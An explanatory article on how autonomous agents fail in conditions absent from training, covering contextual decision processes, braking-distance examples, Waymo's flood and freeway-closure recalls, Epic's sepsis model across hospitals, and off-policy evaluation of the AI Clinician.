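# Safe behaviour in situations absent from training: why autonomous agents need it and how explicit context representations aim to provide it

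## What does it mean for a situation to be absent from training?

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly chooses actions and whose actions affect what happens next. Examples include software that steers a car, sets insulin doses or places orders on a stock exchange. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that engineers train on experience. This experience may be recordings of an expert at work (imitation learning) or the agent's own trial and error, mostly in simulation, with a numerical reward for good outcomes (reinforcement learning).

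An agent's training never covers every situation it could meet. The training distribution is the range of situations an agent met in training, together with how often each occurred. A driving simulator might contain ten thousand kilometres of dry motorway, some rain and no ice, but a car trained in it may still meet a frozen road. Researchers use the term zero-shot generalization for performance in new conditions without any further training. Safety in those conditions depends on whether the agent avoids serious harm before a person can step in. An agent can generalize poorly and still be safe, for example if a car cannot drive on ice but pulls over without hurting anyone.

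### A car that has only met dry road

A car at speed v, braking as hard as its grip on the road allows, stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it needs about 25 m on dry road, with friction of 0.8, and about 102 m on ice, with friction of 0.2. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on synthetic driving video, uses 0.82 for dry road and 0.24 for fresh snow. At the same speed, the snow figure gives a stopping distance of about 85 m.

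Suppose a policy trained only on dry road has learned to brake 40 m before an obstacle. On dry road the car stops with almost 15 m to spare. On ice the same braking reduces the squared speed by only 2 × 0.2 × 9.81 × 40, or about 157, from 400 to 243, so the car hits the obstacle at about 15.6 m/s (56 km/h).

The policy worked as it had in training. Its speed and distance readings were the same as in every successful training stop, and only the effect of the brakes had changed. A situation can also be absent from training and still be harmless. By the same calculation, 40 m is enough to stop at any friction coefficient above about 0.51, so this policy would stop in time on many damp roads that were absent from its training.

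### Context, and a model that contains it

Friction is the context in this example. Context means conditions that influence the effects of an agent's actions and change slowly or not at all during a task. A patient's physiology is context for a dosing agent, and a market regime is context for a trading agent.

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task, the Markov decision process, does not include context. It consists of states S, actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) added a context c. In the version given in *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026), the states and actions are the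 same in every context, while the transitions T_c, rewards R_c and starting-state distribution ρ_c depend on c. Each value of c gives an ordinary decision process, and the family of these processes is called a contextual Markov decision process.

Friction or a patient's age could be included in the state, but the model would then generalize less well than one that keeps such fixed features separate. Hallak and colleagues considered this option using the example of blood sugar in diabetes patients, which depends heavily on age and gender. Neither changes during the measurements, so a state space that included them would split into separate blocks with no transitions between them.

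A context can cover many features of a task. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that in driving, location affects where a car starts, road surface affects its transitions, weather and light affect its observations, and the journey requested affects its reward. They define the context as constant throughout an episode, which is one run of the task. In practice, the context can change during an episode. Biedenkapp gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Friction changes abruptly, then stays roughly constant until the robot changes surface again.

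A context-oblivious policy, π(s), receives only the current observation, while a context-aware policy, π(s,c), also receives the context. In the braking example, s is speed and distance, so π(s) has to use the same braking point on every road. If it is trained on both dry road and ice, it must either start braking at 102 m everywhere, which is much earlier than necessary on a dry road, or crash on ice. A context-aware policy can start braking at 25 m on dry road and 102 m on ice, plus a margin in each case.

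Biedenkapp gives a simple example with two contexts and two actions, each with the value 0 or 1, and a reward of 1 only when action and context differ. An agent with access to the context earns the reward every time. If both contexts are equally common, an agent without access earns it half the time whatever it does, and training cannot improve this because the right action depends on the context, which the agent cannot observe. Biedenkapp acknowledges that the example exaggerates. A camera image often shows the snow, for instance, so part of the context is already in s. But the problem still affects common practice, because domain randomization, which means training across many randomly varied versions of a simulated environment, normally produces a policy of the form π(s).

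### Inside the range, beyond it, and in new combinations

"Absent from training" covers several kinds of situation, some much harder than others. Suppose the car's policy does receive the friction value, and training covered values near 0.7 and near 0.9.

A road with friction 0.8 is new but lies inside the trained range, so handling it is interpolation. Suppose the policy has learned the right braking distances at the two ends of the range, 29.1 m and 22.7 m, and draws a straight line between them. At 0.8 the line gives 25.9 m, which is close enough to the true 25.5 m that the error hardly matters.

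Ice, at 0.2, lies outside the range, so the policy has to extrapolate. Extending the same straight line to 0.2 gives a distance of about 45 m, but the true distance is 102 m. The policy received the exact context and would still have crashed, because it had learned a line that fits well between 0.7 and 0.9 rather than the formula that produces the distances. The notation π(s,c) specifies what information reaches the policy, but not how the policy will respond to a value it has never received.

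The remaining possibility is a new combination of familiar values. For example, the slope of the road might also vary, and training might include level roads with friction of 0.8 and 0.4 and a 10% downhill with friction of 0.8, but never a slippery hill. The car needs about 25 m to stop on the dry level road, 51 m on the slippery level road and 29 m on the dry hill. A policy that treats slope and friction separately would add the hill's extra 4 m to the 51 m and brake at 55 m. On the slippery hill the car actually needs about 68 m, 13 m more than the policy allows, because the slope cancels part of a braking force that is already weak.

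Kirk and colleagues call this last case combinatorial interpolation. Each training context can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for each factor. If training varied the factors only in certain combinations, the points form an irregular shape with gaps. A test context may fall inside the shape, in one of its gaps (combinatorial interpolation), or beyond its outer boundary (extrapolation). Kirk and colleagues also note that when two factors always vary together in training, a policy cannot learn that they can vary separately, and every kind of generalization gets harder.

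Terminology varies a little. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) defines the out-of-distribution setting as one where the training and test distributions have different supports. A distribution's support is, loosely, the set of contexts that can occur under it. In practice, a situation is out-of-distribution if it has a value beyond the trained range or a combination of values never trained on. An unseen value well inside the range does not count, nor does a condition that was merely rare in training, though a policy may handle rare conditions badly too.

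Often the factor that changes was never a variable in training. If the simulator's designers set friction as a constant, the agent has no trained range of friction to go beyond. Even a policy that takes friction as an input has no input for a trailer coming loose or brakes fading with heat. The agent may notice that the car is slowing less than it should, but nothing in its training connects that effect with a remedy. Kirk and colleagues remark, without a formal proof, that it is easy to construct contextual Markov decision processes in which generalizing to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of those contexts. Every claim that an agent generalizes rests on some assumption about how the new conditions resemble the old ones.

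The standard way of scoring generalization can also hide unsafe behaviour in rare contexts. Kirk and colleagues define the generalization gap as the average reward in the training contexts minus the average reward in the test contexts. An agent that acts at random can have a gap of zero, so they advise reading the gap alongside test performance. But both figures are averages over contexts, so if one test road in a hundred is icy, a policy that crashes on every icy road can still score well unless the penalty for a crash is very large.

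### Why an error costs an agent more than a classifier

An agent's mistake affects what it faces next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph gets the same next photograph anyway. The car on ice, for example, should be standing still after 25 m of braking, but it is doing about 17 m/s with less than 15 m to go. The policy never encountered that combination of speed and distance on dry road, because its own braking prevented it. The ice has therefore put the car in an unfamiliar state, and the policy must now act without experience of either the ice or the state.

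*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) considers a learner that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε at each step, as measured on the situations the expert visited. A single mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never visited, where it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps. With a chance ε of this happening at each of T steps, and up to T further mistakes each time, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. If ε is one in a thousand and the task has 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at ε throughout.

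The worst case is worse when actions are continuous, as steering angles and doses are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system is stable and damps out disturbances by itself. In their proof, the learner's data fit two possible systems, and a policy that copies the expert well enough will destabilize one of them. The learner does not know how its system responds to actions, which in the terms used above means that it does not know its context. Data that spread widely enough around the expert's path limit the error, and policies that commit to several actions at a time also limited it in simulation.

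A well-known remedy for compounding errors is to let the learner act, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and train it again on the answers. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still treats this as a standard method for robots. It helps with states the learner can reach during training, as does reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn to recover from its own mistakes. But if training includes no ice, neither method gives the learner practice in states that occur only on ice.

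A collision, an overdose or an executed trade cannot be undone, so an agent cannot always experiment to find out what conditions it is in. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a robot that may explore a new landscape and retry its task with one that has "only one chance to get it right". Kirk and colleagues observe that even agents that continue to learn after deployment must already be reasonably good on the first day to be safe to deploy.

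### The 2020 argument, and two meanings of "explicit"

In *Adapting to Unseen Environments through Explicit Representation of Context*, Tutum and Miikkulainen (2020) argue that agents in driving, robotics, health care and finance will routinely meet situations they have not seen. These tasks are too complex for designers to list every such situation in advance, so training on hand-made scenarios does not scale. They therefore propose separating context from skill, so that one part of the agent works out what conditions hold and adjusts how another part reacts to the immediate situation. The idea came from poker, where a network that models the opponent had helped a second network choose its moves, including against opponents much stronger than any in training. A follow-up by Tutum, Abdulquddos and Miikkulainen (2020), *Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context*,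 criticises ordinary training more sharply, saying that agents can interpolate within it but "cannot extrapolate much beyond it".

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third does not follow from them. Training will have gaps because designers cannot foresee every situation, yet a separate context signal may not fill those gaps. Separating context from the rest of the input assumes that much of what is new in a new situation lies in a few slowly changing conditions, and that the right response to those conditions follows a pattern the agent can learn from the cases it has. Braking fits these assumptions well, since one formula covers both dry road and ice. However, the straight-line policy above had a separate friction signal and was still wrong by more than half on ice. Only experiments can show how often the approach works.

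Authors use the word "explicit" in two senses, which matters when reading those experiments. Tutum and Miikkulainen use it to describe the architecture. Their Context+Skill system has a dedicated context module, but the agent isn't told the strength of gravity or drag, so the module has to infer these from experience. Ndir and colleagues use "explicit context" to mean that the agent receives the true value of the context alongside its observation. They compare such agents with agents that infer the context and agents that get no help with it. By their usage, Context+Skill belongs with the agents that infer the context.

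An explicit context representation is a separate signal inside the agent that stands for the context and serves as input to the part that chooses actions. The term covers both given and inferred context. Given context reaches the agent as measured or known values, such as a friction reading or a patient's weight. Inferred context is the agent's own estimate from its recent observations and actions, for instance from how much the car slowed the last time it braked.

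## What happens when self-driving cars meet conditions they cannot handle?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs thousands of driverless cars in American cities. When it finds a safety defect, it files a report with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and recalls the cars. Waymo owns all of them, so a recall usually means new software or new limits on where they drive. Its reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several conditions the cars handled badly.

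To get through a difficult condition, a car has to recognise it, choose a suitable response and rank the danger correctly against other hazards on the road. The fix depends on which step fails, because better recognition does not help when a car detects a danger and still drives into it.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today.

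The car had recognised at least the possibility of a flood, but its response was too weak. Waymo described the defect in general terms, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, and the software may have been unsure how deep the water was, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to keep going. Suppose driving into deep water does harm L, stopping does harm C, and p is the probability that the water is too deep. Driving on then has an expected harm of pL, so the car should stop whenever p is greater than C/L. If driving into deep water would be a thousand times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above one in a thousand. Waymo has not disclosed how its software makes this choice.

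On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed and permitted to operate. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo called these limits an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. The limits made cars less likely to encounter floodwater, but did not change what they would do if they encountered it.

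### Closed freeway lanes

When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Waymo's cars soon also had difficulty with roadworks. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

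The Phoenix events were failures of recognition. For the Bay Area events, Waymo said that the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which leaves unclear how many of the seven cars had each problem. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* suggests that cars may have used closed lanes to get around backed-up traffic. If so, the software may have treated the stationary queue as a collision hazard and the empty lane behind the cones as room to avoid it. Software that penalises hitting the queue much more than crossing a line of cones will choose the closed lane, even if it has identified every cone.

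The June remedy addressed both explanations. Waymo updated the software to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. It also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that on 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and on 6 November another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. In a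 traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him and he stayed behind the police, which is safe even for a driver who does not know the manoeuvre's purpose.

Waymo narrowed its operating conditions again on 6 November so its cars would be less likely to meet closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo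 from driving on freeways* (2026).

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, according to the documents Rivers cites. The press also reported a figure of 3,871, which is the size of the June recall. At the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

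The problem's return is more worrying than the original failures because Waymo had diagnosed it, changed the software and put the cars back on freeways. Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had already counted the June recall as Waymo's third failed quick fix. Waymo attributes the autumn events to unusual circumstances and may be right, but a repair that works only for closures engineers have already studied will keep failing as road crews set out cones in new ways.

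### An officer out of sight

The recall for hand signals followed a crash in May 2026. A Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's command once the car could no longer detect the officer.

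In this case the car recognised the signal and chose the right response, but failed to stick to it. The officer was still controlling the junction while hidden from the car, and a context-oblivious policy would have no way to take that into account. Waymo has not published how its software stores such information, but the crash illustrates why an agent needs to remember some conditions it observed earlier. The company finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

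Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that had stopped or were stopping sometimes set off again too early, and that it had already updated the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said the fix was in place.

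### Were these situations absent from training?

Outsiders do not know what caused these failures. Waymo has not published a full account of what its driving software was trained on, and its 2026 filings on floods and construction zones leave the cause of the defect blank. A car could have entered a closed lane because its training included no closures like that one, because it included too few, or because engineers gave the wrong weight to crossing cones. The car's behaviour would look much the same in each case.

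Some evidence suggests that the conditions were at least partly foreseen. The software could identify possible floodwater, so engineers had evidently prepared it for water in some form. Baron reported that Waymo's software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, had named construction and police activity among the things that can differ on freeways before the company launched its freeway service. In a letter to the industry described by CarPro, NHTSA said that emergency scenes are part of everyday driving, not rare "edge cases".

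Koopman gives a more specific explanation in comments relayed by Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. He says Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples rather than following rules that engineers wrote. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unfamiliar setting, as with the slippery hill in the braking example. His explanation is plausible for the cone incidents, but he too is working from outside the company. It fits the flood less well, because there the car detected the danger and still drove on.

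### How the cars compare with human drivers

According to Potter, Waymo says its cars, when driving without a person at the wheel, have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

A peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles also found large reductions in several types of crash. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports that the cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with reported injuries than the human benchmark. The benchmark estimates how often human drivers crash in the areas where Waymo operates, based on police-reported crashes and traffic volume.

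Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, and outsiders depend largely on its own mileage figures because the United States has no national requirement for operators to report the miles they drive. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The falling rate supports the claim that Waymo's safety is improving, but does not by itself show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

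Even if the comparisons are right, they provide little evidence of how safely Waymo's cars handle closed freeway lanes, because the cars drove the study's 56.7 million miles before the company opened freeway rides to the public. Crash rates also leave out dangerous events that end without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane events of October and November 2026, so its crash count does not include them, although any of them could have put a car among road workers at speed.

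A low average failure rate can also hide failures that many cars share. Suppose 100 cars pass a lane closure every night, and the cones are laid out differently each night. If each car has a human driver with an independent 1% chance of misreading the layout, about one car a night will enter the closed lanes. Now suppose all 100 cars run the same software, which misreads one layout in a hundred. The long-run average is still one car a night, but no cars enter on 99 nights out of 100, and all 100 enter on the other night. A road crew may be able to deal with one car in the closed lanes, but many cars entering on the same night are much more dangerous.

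Waymo's record shows some of this clustering. Of the 13 construction-zone events in the June filing, 12 happened on two days. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reported an earlier case in which two Waymo cars hit the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, leading to the company's first recall. Human drivers also make mistakes in the same difficult places, but they vary more in how they see and react than copies of one program do. Shared software does make repairs faster. In June, Waymo updated every car capable of driverless operation within two weeks. But an incomplete repair leaves every car with the same weakness.

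### Keeping cars away, asking for help and stopping

Waymo's most dependable remedy has been to keep its cars out of conditions they cannot handle. For example, a car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. More selective limits depend on knowing in advance where the danger will be. A company can mark planned roadworks on its maps and avoid certain roads when heavy rain is forecast, but it cannot map a traffic break that police have just started. The three incursions on 9 November happened after Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions to avoid closed lanes.

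Waymo has remote staff who advise a car when its software cannot work out what is going on. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that a delay in getting help becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. At that speed a car travels about 31 m every second, so it would cover more than 150 m during a five-second wait for an answer. On a city street, the car can often slow down or wait while a person looks at the scene.

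Remote help can also fall far short when a problem affects a whole city, even if staffing is adequate for occasional, unrelated problems. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that responses were delayed.

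If help does not come in time, the usual fallback is to stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue. The car in San Antonio would have been right to stop before it reached the water, but stopping once it was in the flood might have left it stranded as the water rose.

Stopping is harder to use as a fallback at high speed. At the friction coefficient of 0.8 used earlier for dry road, a car needs about 8 m to brake to a stop from 40 km/h and about 62 m from 70 mph. If a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane, a driver approaching at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 110 m to stop. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually safer, but there may be no shoulder, or emergency vehicles may need it. Even at low speed, a stationary car can do harm by being in the way. Before Waymo moved onto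 freeways, its cars had repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco, as Baron notes.

Pulling over can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her along. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after most collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

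## Why are unfamiliar conditions dangerous in health care and finance?

Developers of medical software often sell it to hospitals they have never studied. Hospitals differ in the patients they admit, the laboratory equipment they use, and how their staff treat illness and keep records. These conditions change over the years, and new software can also change them, because doctors who receive an alert may order different tests.

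Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a treatment policy validated in one hospital may fail in another that documents care or organises its staff differently. The risk is greater for software that chooses treatments than for software that only predicts, because treatment choices affect which situations the software must handle next. The further a policy departs from what doctors normally do, the fewer records exist of the situations it leads to.

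### A sepsis warning in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculated its score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Clinicians still decided on treatment, so the model's errors could affect patients only through those decisions.

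In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan.

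The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, almost one in five, but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it did catch, only 183 had not already received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to investigate about 38 stays with alerts to find one patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Unfamiliar patients may explain little of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way can score well by picking out patients whose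 doctors already suspect sepsis, but it is much less useful for patients whose doctors have missed it. The Michigan team excluded the model's scores that came after a clinician had acted.

A comparison of nine hospitals provides clearer evidence that local conditions matter. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model at each hospital, from more than 800,000 encounters in total. The AUROC ranged from 0.72 in the hospital where sepsis was least common (4% of encounters) to 0.56 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing, in the two where it was most common (about 12%). The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital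 factors*, possibly because sepsis is harder to pick out among patients who are already very sick.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. It performed better than the first version at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Local retraining may explain some of the improvement, but the study did not test the second version without retraining, and Epic had also made other changes.

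Even after the model was retrained, hospitals needed different alert levels to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, Michigan had to set its alert level at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's level. Laboratory routines also affected when hospitals could rely on the score. Epic advises against relying on it during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, which was the situation in 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. False alarms remained common everywhere, and staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

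Accuracy can vary just as much inside one hospital system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and recorded its scores for 198,494 encounters without showing them to clinicians. For sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The researchers detected no decline over time, which is somewhat reassuring because the training data were about a year old, but the study lasted less than six months.

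### Choosing treatments from other doctors' records

Unlike a sepsis alert, which leaves the treatment to a doctor, the AI Clinician recommended doses. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It sorted patients into 750 states and, for each four-hour period, recommended an amount of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers used reinforcement learning to find the policy that, judging by past records, would give patients the best chance of being alive after 90 days, and they tested it only on such records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, called it "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly.

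Researchers cannot ethically let an untested policy experiment on patients in intensive care. They therefore estimate how it would perform from the histories of patients whom other doctors treated, a method known as off-policy evaluation. A common version, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients who received the treatment the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, define the weight of one patient's history as

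w = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π_b is the doctors' policy, π_e is the new policy, and the product runs over all treatment decisions in the history. If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, π_e is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement therefore reduces the weight of the whole history to zero.

Patients whose treatment matches the recommendation at every decision quickly become rare as the number of decisions grows. Gottesman and colleagues used records of 19,275 patients, with about 13 decisions each. If doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended treatment at every decision, the whole sequence would match for one patient in 2¹³, or 8,192, which leaves two or three patients in the data set. At 80% agreement, there would be about 1,060. Other versions of the method make better use of the data but usually introduce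 some bias, and Gottesman and colleagues considered all of them unreliable for sepsis treatment.

Gaps in the records can also make a harmful policy look good. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records contain many bad outcomes with treatment and almost no outcomes without it. The algorithm then recommends the option that doctors almost never tried. Off-policy evaluation may miss this mistake. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that when researchers evaluate a policy of never treating critical patients, those who died under treatment carry almost no weight, so most of the bad outcomes barely affect the policy's score.

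This problem was central to a dispute over the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues reported in 2019 that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for that policy leaves out everyone who received a drug, so it rests on the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommended higher vasopressor doses on average than the doctors gave. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that the method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors, so a high score by itself is weak evidence.

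As a precaution, the developers allowed the AI Clinician to recommend only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. The developers also checked their model of how patients' conditions change by simulating the doctors' own policy, which gave a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model was accurate for the decisions doctors usually made, but it does not establish what would happen under a different policy.

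Staying close to common treatments does not remove confounding, which occurs when something that influenced the doctor's choice also affected the outcome. For example, doctors may give less fluid to patients who look stronger than their test results suggest. Those patients might do well for reasons missing from the records. Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician, note that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every such factor.

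The way programmers summarise a patient can change the recommended treatment. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The later runs recommended the same treatment as the first run only 26% of the time, although the patients and the learning method were the same. Most of the recommendations therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of clusters.

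Researchers still rarely test such policies on people. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies published since 2016 and found three with prospective human trials and two with simulated ones. The other 45 relied on historical data alone. In 43 of the studies, the researchers rearranged the data into equal time periods, as the AI Clinician's developers did with their four-hour steps.

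Doctors do not work at regular intervals, and Frost and colleagues found that grouping patient records into equal time periods can badly distort what happened. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 9:00 and raises the insulin at 9:30. If both events fall in the same four-hour period, the processed data can make the high reading look like a result of the extra insulin. In real intensive-care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs.

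Frost and colleagues then trained insulin-dosing agents on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients and let them treat patients in the same simulator, where the time between decisions varied. Agents trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from. Evaluation on rearranged data had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. The simulated delays were random, whereas real doctors act faster when a patient deteriorates, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital.

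### An insulin dose for a different patient

An insulin dose that is safe for one patient can be dangerous for another with the same blood glucose reading. Suppose an agent has learned from patients whose glucose falls by 2 mmol/L for each unit of insulin. It reads a level of 12 mmol/L, aims for 6 and gives 3 units. If the patient is more sensitive and their glucose falls by 3 mmol/L per unit, this dose brings the level down to 3, well below the usual lower limit of 3.9.

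*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator for testing agents on this problem. Simulated patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb and clear it, and the agent cannot observe these differences. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, but the patients do not always follow its advice.

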